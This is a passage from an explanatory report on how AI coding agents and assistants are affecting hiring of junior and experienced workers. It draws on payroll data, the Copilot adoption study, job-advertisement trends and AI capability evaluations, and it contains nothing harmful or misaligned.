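| Agree what customers may change, and until when | Product manager and senior engineer | Summarise customers' complaints | Product manager and senior engineer |
| Choose how the new address reaches the warehouse | Senior engineer | Suggest and compare designs | Senior engineer |
| Write the form, the code behind it and the tests | Junior engineers | Most or all of it | The engineer who gave the agent the task |
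| Review the change | Another engineer, often a senior | Make a first pass for mistakes | An engineer with authority to approve it |
| Run the tests and security scan | Software | Fix whatever fails | The reviewer, who sees the results |
| Release the feature | An authorised engineer | Prepare the release and watch for errors | The same engineer |
| Deal with a failure at night | The engineer on call | Search the records and propose a repair | The engineer on call |

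Agents can take over nearly all of the third step, which takes up most of a junior's week. The seniors Yu and Moon interviewed were already using AI for such work. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites an October report by GitHub, which found that agents now take part in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

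Suppose the new form lets a thief redirect a laptop after the order has passed its fraud check. The tests all pass because nobody thought to write one for this case. The shop refunds the customer, the engineer on call switches the feature off, and the reviewer has to explain why they approved it. The reviewer would also have had to answer for the code if a junior, rather than an agent, had written it. The need for someone to answer for faults is therefore a reason to keep the reviewer, but not much of a reason to prefer a junior to an agent.

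### Developers under 26 have lost the most

Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen substantially since ChatGPT's release, according to the latest payroll data in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated on 21 October 2026. It has fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. The losses seem to reach further up the age range than in customer service, where employment fell only among agents up to age 30.

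Tech Times UK reports that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% "from 2024". It took the figure from CNBC, which took it from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, so the size and starting date of the fall are less certain than the fact that employment fell.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has since narrowed. This is surprising if firms wanted fewer young developers, since lower demand would normally weaken their pay. One explanation is that firms cut back mainly on lower-paid recruits. A company with five juniors on $80,000 and five on $120,000 pays them $100,000 on average. If it stops refilling the $80,000 posts, the average eventually rises to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise.

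So many people studied computing that a shortage of young developers is an unlikely explanation for pay rising while hiring fell. The Associated Press' *Computer science grads focus on AI skills in choppy job market* (2026) reports unemployment of about 7.1% among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates, compared with between 5% and 6% for all recent graduates. The article attributes this partly to the huge numbers who enrolled during the coding boom, so their unemployment could have risen even if firms had kept hiring as many juniors as before.

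In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board used the government's monthly household survey to follow occupations that involve a lot of programming, which employ about 3.7% of American workers. Across all ages, employment in these occupations has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but at not much more than half the earlier rate, according to The Decoder. Crane and Soto found that coders' industries hadn't slowed enough to explain the slowdown, so something must have affected coders in particular. It may have been AI, but it may also have been firms in many industries hiring too many programmers in 2021.

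A job's scope seems to matter as well as the worker's age. Yu and Moon cite a 27.5% fall in US programmer employment between 2023 and 2025. This probably refers to the official category of computer programmers, which excludes software developers. Programmers in this category mostly turn other people's designs into code, so even those with 20 years' experience can have narrow jobs. However, some of the fall may only reflect employers renaming the same jobs.

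### What happened when firms bought an AI coding assistant

None of these figures shows whether AI caused the decline among juniors. Raymond and Dillon come much closer, because they found that firms adopted AI at different times for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans. They studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions while a developer works. GitHub launched the version for companies in January 2023.

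Developers at a large company can't simply install a tool like GitHub Copilot. Legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve it first, which is much easier when they are already meeting to review the company's GitHub contract. Companies had set the dates of these reviews before Copilot existed. A company with a review in spring 2023 could easily add Copilot then, while one with a review in autumn 2024 had to wait or arrange a separate approval. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare companies with early and late reviews almost as if the dates were random. The 5,414 companies they studied employ 38% of American programmers.

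A year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. That average includes many companies whose decision the review didn't change. For those that adopted Copilot because of the review, the estimated effects on quarterly hiring are much larger:

| Group | Change in hiring |
|---|---|
| All technical staff | Down 29% |
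| Junior software engineers | Down about 40% |
| Experienced software engineers | No clear change |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | No clear change |

The 29% drop means roughly 39 technical recruits a quarter instead of 55, at companies with 8,000 employees on average. That is too small a change to show up in the total number of technical staff within a year. The number of people leaving did not rise either.

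These results help separate the effects of being young and having a narrow job, which is difficult in most of the research because young workers tend to have narrow jobs. Raymond and Dillon scored each role by how much coding its descriptions mentioned before Copilot. Companies cut back on hiring for roles that were both junior and code-heavy, but neither trait alone was enough to predict a fall. Adopting Copilot lowered the share of junior technical recruits who went into code-heavy roles from 72% to 52%. So a graduate who wanted to look after a company's servers was about as employable as before, and so was an engineer with ten years' experience who spent most of the day writing code.

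The contract reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on accountant hiring after it. General budget cuts at review time would probably have affected both. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, but the method makes it unlikely that this affected the results.

Some of the juniors these companies didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere, so the total number of junior jobs probably fell by less than 40%. The data also end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code for a developer to accept. Agents that complete a whole ticket could have a larger effect, or they could create more work for the people who direct them.

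Copilot also explains only part of the slump. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to a wider contraction. Monthly hiring at companies that never adopted Copilot fell from 27 people per 1,000 workers in January 2022 to 18 in December 2024.

### Vacancies are recovering, mostly for seniors

US software job advertisements on the job site Indeed rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7%, according to the site's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab. Software advertisements were about 37% below their pre-pandemic level before the rise and still 27.5% below it by mid-2026.

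Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups. The 71% does not by itself show a sharp turn towards experience, because most software vacancies were already senior. In the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) classed 69.3% of software advertisements as senior and only 4.5% as entry-level.

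Suppose there were 100 software advertisements in May 2025, 69 of them senior, and 114 a year later. If 71% of the 14 extra ones are senior, there are now 79 senior advertisements, an increase of about 14%, the same as for software advertisements overall. The recovery has therefore hardly changed the mix, which had already shifted towards seniors before it began.

Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology job advertisements on Indeed rose by nine percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one point. Whether AI or something else caused this shift, it may have affected young workers more than the small entry-level decline suggests. Indeed's entry-level jobs typically ask for no more than a year's experience, and mid-level jobs for two to four, so many of the missing mid-level jobs would have gone to people aged 24 or 25,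 whom the payroll study counts among its youngest workers. The entry-level share was also so small to begin with that losing one point could mean losing a fifth of it.

Indeed Hiring Lab points out that the recovery began at about the time Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If agents make software much cheaper, customers may want so much more of it that firms need more developers. TPRI, a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have had this effect on software before (TPRI, 2026). It is less clear so far whether the new AI tools are having the same effect, because Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps but no rise in how much people used them.

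Firms may also be hiring because they are building AI products, which would increase demand for developers even if AI made nobody more productive. The large share of new job advertisements with AI in the title fits this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software job advertisements mentioned AI somewhere by April 2026, but a mention can refer to anything from designing a model to being willing to use an AI assistant.

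### What employers now ask of a junior

Employers are advertising fewer junior software jobs, and they have raised the requirements for the jobs they still call junior. Westby and colleagues used a database of nearly all US online job advertisements to compare software jobs asking for up to three years' experience with those asking for at least four. In the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, junior advertisements fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. This relative decline was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering, where AI could do much less of the work.

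Because the study defines a junior job by the experience it requires, part of the 15% may come from rewritten advertisements. Suppose employers advertise 100 junior and 100 senior jobs, and then ask for four years' experience instead of three in eight of the junior ones. There are now 92 junior and 108 senior advertisements:

relative change = 92/108 − 1 = −15%

There are as many jobs as before, and the work may be the same too, but a graduate with three years' experience can no longer apply for eight of those jobs.

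Westby and colleagues found something like this happening. Requirements rose mainly because employers asked for more experience under the same job titles, not because they advertised more jobs with senior titles. NPower's *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026), based partly on discussions with employers, says they now want two to three years' experience even from early-career staff.

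In the remaining junior advertisements, employers also asked more often for problem-solving, communication and attention to detail. They did not ask more often for specialist AI skills, such as PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models. This pattern would make sense if juniors now have to notice when an agent has misunderstood a ticket, or ask the product manager what the ticket meant.

Employers may have become choosier because of layoffs rather than AI. Technology companies laid off many workers in the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, and earlier research that Westby and colleagues cite shows that employers ask for more when plenty of people are looking for work. A company that can get someone with four years' experience for a junior job has little reason to advertise for a graduate. Mechanical engineering is a poor check on this explanation because it had no comparable hiring boom and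 no surplus of experienced workers afterwards.

It is also unclear how strictly employers apply the new requirements. Raymond and Dillon found no measurable change in the education or experience of junior software engineers hired by companies that adopted Copilot. Experienced recruits, however, had about 1.3 more years of experience and more often held a master's degree or doctorate. The two studies cover different employers and periods, so both could be right. But employers who advertise for three years' experience may still hire someone with one.

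### Computer science graduates in New York

In New York City, advertisements for entry-level computer and mathematical jobs have fallen by 49% since 2022, according to the Center for an Urban Future, a nonprofit research group. Wilkins (2026) reported the group's findings in September in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*.

Most of this fall may have little to do with computing. An earlier report from the same group found that all entry-level openings in the city fell by 37% between 2022 and 2024, according to Bloomberg's *For young New York job hunters, entry-level roles are vanishing*. If the 49% fall in computing jobs covered the same years, 51 would remain for every 100 in 2022, about 19% fewer than the 63 for entry-level jobs of all kinds. The 49% may include later years, so the difference could be smaller.

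Openings also fell sharply in office administration, finance, the arts, and education and libraries. Employers can't easily hand a beginner's job in education or libraries to a chatbot, which suggests that a weak market for beginners in general accounts for much of the decline. Wilkins also mentions technology companies reversing their pandemic hiring, and doubts that entry-level jobs would return if chatbots disappeared.

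The number of paid internships in the city also fell, from nearly 11,000 in 2019 to just under 7,000 in 2024. That makes it harder for students to get the experience that employers now ask for in advertisements for junior jobs.

Universities told the Associated Press that most computing graduates still find jobs eventually, increasingly at small businesses that want help with AI. One student, Jack Zemke, sent out hundreds of applications and got almost no response before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote the use of AI there. A year later, he moved to an AI startup. Neither employer is likely to be in the payroll sample, which has few very small firms and no new ones. If many graduates have taken similar routes, the payroll data overstate how many junior developer jobs have disappeared.

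### Will other occupations follow?

Junior office workers in other occupations may already be in the same position, since the gap in the payroll data hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded. But weaker demand for graduates could also explain the gap outside computing, and no other occupation has a study like the Copilot one to separate that effect from AI's.

Software differs from most office work because a machine can check much of the result. An agent can run tests on its code, see that one fails, and try again without taking up anyone's time. A contract has no such test, and a badly worded clause may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute years later. On this view, the occupations most likely to follow software are those with some automatic check, such as bookkeeping, where the accounts have to balance.

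However, the lack of an automatic test may protect beginners less than it seems to, because they make plenty of mistakes and their work has to be checked too. If a law firm partner needs an hour to check an associate's draft and an hour to check AI's, the associate has no advantage. The associate is safer if AI's mistakes are harder to find and checking its draft takes three hours.

Developers also got good AI tools earlier than most people. By mid-2025, 62% of the companies in the Copilot study had adopted it. Only 6% of accounting job advertisements mention AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, although the share is growing there and in marketing, finance and human resources. If accountancy follows software, firms should hire fewer trainees within about a year of adopting AI that does trainees' work. Hiring should fall most for trainees who spend most of the week reconciling figures, and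 only a little for those who visit clients. If it fell equally for both, AI would be a less convincing explanation.

The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 makes software a worse guide to how far junior employment could fall in other occupations. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive that AI hadn't caused the collapse in technology hiring but might be slowing the recovery. In occupations where employers didn't hire too many people in 2021, they have no excess staff to cut, so fewer junior jobs should disappear than in software, even if AI becomes just as good at the work.

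Other occupations also seem to be recovering. Indeed Hiring Lab found that advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI generally fell furthest between May 2022 and May 2026, but rebounded most in the last year of that period. AI may have started to create demand in these occupations, or the jobs that fell furthest may simply have had the most room to recover.

Software may differ most from other fields in how much demand can grow. A company whose programmers become twice as productive can usually think of more software to build, and some of that work may go to juniors. But a listed company needs only one audit of its annual accounts, however cheap audits become. If AI does the routine testing, an audit firm can't replace its trainees' lost work by selling the same client more audits of those accounts.

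## Will experienced workers stay protected as AI improves?

If AI does an audit firm's routine testing, the firm needs fewer trainees, but it still needs people who can decide what an odd result means. Those people are safe as long as AI is worse at such decisions or a person still has to make them. Most of the employment data are too old to show whether their position is changing. The American payroll records stop in June 2026, and the Copilot and Danish data stop much earlier. Tests of AI are more recent, but many involve AI research, which is the work AI companies most want to automate.

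### How long a task can AI finish?

The evaluator METR measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR has the model attempt a set of tasks, then fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

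The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 27 hours would become 270 in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. An assignment that long usually goes to someone experienced, while a junior programmer's ticket may take a few hours.

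Even people who follow these figures closely have underestimated them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra describes her January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours, and by early March a new one had reached about 12. But the margin of error for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the latest set are also mostly estimates.

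METR also set some tasks that no program can mark. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, but staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Models are improving at these tasks too, though there are too few of them to estimate a trend.

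### A model that chose experiments better than experts

Deciding what to try next is closer to senior work than writing code is. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill separately, using eight AI research problems. The model under test never wrote code. It described an experiment, another AI agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then chose the next experiment. The 24 human experts they recruited worked in the same way. Everyone had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip, and at least two experts attempted each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt:

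compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ time the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed about 10 hours of computing time for every 23 the expert needed. An attempt cost $282 on average with the model and $9,123 with an expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

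This is the strongest evidence that experienced people's advantage is shrinking, but it covers only part of their work. Someone else had chosen the problems, and the models could see a score after each experiment, whereas a senior researcher often has to work out what would count as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the multiplier of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores.

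The best experts also measured how much results varied by chance between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models did not invent anything new to the research literature in the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified. The experts didn't either, so the test is not evidence that inventiveness protects them.

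Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would get a low score.

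### Senior job advertisements are the most exposed

Most exposure measures give a junior and a senior in the same occupation the same score. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, instead scored the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They measured exposure by time saved, much like the β score. On average, senior positions were more exposed than junior or mid-level ones.

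Some of this difference may come from the mix of industries. Exposure was highest in finance, professional services and information, and lowest in restaurants and hotels, shops, and transport. Even if junior and senior actuaries were equally exposed, the average for junior jobs could still be lower because it includes jobs such as waiting tables.

Employers seem to have responded to AI. From the third quarter of 2023, the average job advertisement became less exposed to AI. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of that decline to firms advertising a different mix of jobs and 39% to firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. The decline began earlier for senior jobs, where the changing mix accounted for 71% of it. Changes to tasks played a larger part for junior jobs.

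Firms moved away from some exposed senior jobs, for example by advertising for a senior plant engineer instead of a senior financial analyst. This suggests that the stable employment of older workers could hide losses in particular kinds of senior work. It doesn't mean that firms advertised fewer senior jobs overall, and in software the senior share rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that exposed tasks became rarer only in junior advertisements, but they studied firms that were hiring people to introduce AI, so the finding may not hold for employers in general.

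### AI does worse on the work people actually assign

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

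In a November report, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

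Experienced engineers still have a large advantage in some technical work, even at OpenAI, which builds the agents. An insurer or a law firm would probably need more human help than OpenAI does. Longer tasks needed more supervision. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

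One explanation is that AI improves fastest where a program can check the answer. Developers can then train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder for advice on whether two companies should merge. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics, but cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that this may not extend to other work.

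This can't fully explain OpenAI's figures. The agents did badly on code for running models, even though engineers can measure how fast that code runs and whether it gives the right output. The agents may have struggled with the size of OpenAI's systems, or with requirements that nobody had written down.

The gap looks even wider if an employer needs reliable work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an investor and commentator, estimated the length of the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time in companies' own work. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times longer. He acknowledges critics' objection that employees may have given the agents some impossible tasks, which would lower the agents' success rate without showing that a person would have done better.

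### Missing context, checking and the rest of the job

A test of AI has to include the information needed to pass it, but an employer's request often leaves out information needed to do the work well. For example, a senior engineer at a payments company may know that the last attempt to merge two databases lost a day's transactions. An AI agent that gets only the request to merge them could make the same mistake. The engineer's advantage shrinks if the company keeps good records and lets AI search them, even if the AI itself doesn't improve.

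Success rates also leave out the time people spend finding the failures. Suppose a task takes a senior three hours by hand, checking AI's attempt takes an hour, and the senior redoes any task that AI gets wrong:

senior's expected time = checking time + (1 − AI's success rate) × time by hand

The table applies OpenAI's success rates to this example.

| Work given to AI | Success rate | Senior's expected time |
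|---|---|---|
| Checks on training runs | 79% | 1.6 hours |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks overall | 46% | 2.6 hours |
| Code for running models | 25% | 3.3 hours |

Using AI for the code wastes the senior's time. But if automated tests did the checking, the expected time would fall to 2.3 hours, and AI would be worth using even though it fails three times out of four. Better checking could therefore weaken a senior's position as much as a better model could.

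Failures matter more when tasks form a chain. If AI completes 80% of tasks and a project needs five in a row, it finishes only 33% of projects without help. Someone also has to notice that a project is worth starting, and to respond when a customer finds a fault six months later. METR's measure covers none of this, so a horizon of 270 hours wouldn't mean that AI could hold a job for seven weeks. But one manager might be able to give AI the work of 20 experienced people, and the firm would then need far fewer of them.

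### Three paths for senior work

How long experienced workers keep their advantage depends on how far AI improves and on whether people are still held responsible for its work. The table gives three possibilities, which could occur in different occupations at the same time.

| Path | Who loses work first | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays at junior level | Beginners and experienced people with narrow jobs | AI's success on long real-world tasks levels off |
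| AI reaches expert level, but people remain accountable | Experienced specialists who advise the person in charge | Their pay falls relative to that of people who sign the work |
| AI reaches expert level, and no individual has to answer for its work | People who approve routine, low-stakes decisions | Insurers cover unchecked AI work for less than a reviewer costs |

If AI stays at junior level, the pattern in the Copilot study should continue, with firms hiring fewer beginners for code-heavy jobs and about as many experienced engineers as before. Programmers who mainly turn other people's designs into code would be at risk at any age. Evidence that AI had stalled would have to come from companies' own work, because benchmark scores could keep rising after real-world progress had stopped. OpenAI's 46% figure would have to level off, but it doubled between March and October.

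AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If so, a 35-year-old would be taking a risk by planning a career around AI staying at junior level.

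If AI reaches expert level but people must remain accountable, the main losers would be experienced people whose advice someone else acts on. A tax partner who has to sign an opinion could get the analysis from AI instead of from a specialist with 15 years' experience. This fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that expert-level AI displaces the least capable experts first. Each partner could also sign more opinions, so some partners would lose their jobs later. Specialists' pay should fall, and the number of opinions or audits per partner should rise.

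Beginners wouldn't necessarily gain from this. A firm would still need future partners, but it might train only as many beginners as it expected to promote. Those beginners could be learning to question AI's advice from their first week.

If no individual has to answer for AI's work, the employer or the software supplier would pay for mistakes instead. This will most likely start with decisions where mistakes have a known, fairly small cost, such as approving small loans or simple tax returns. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 per return and catches every error, and each missed error costs $2,000. If AI makes an error in one return in 100, unchecked errors cost an average of $20 per return. An insurer could cover them for $25 per return, and the firm would save money by dropping the reviewer. If AI makes an error in one return in 40, unchecked errors cost $50 per return, so the firm would keep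 the reviewer.

Experience would protect workers much less on this path, and employers would save more by replacing experienced workers because their pay is higher. The workers who keep their jobs longest might be those whom clients insist on seeing, including some with little seniority.

Total employment of experienced workers would probably be slow to change on any of these paths. Hiring and starting pay for people with ten years' experience would show a change sooner.
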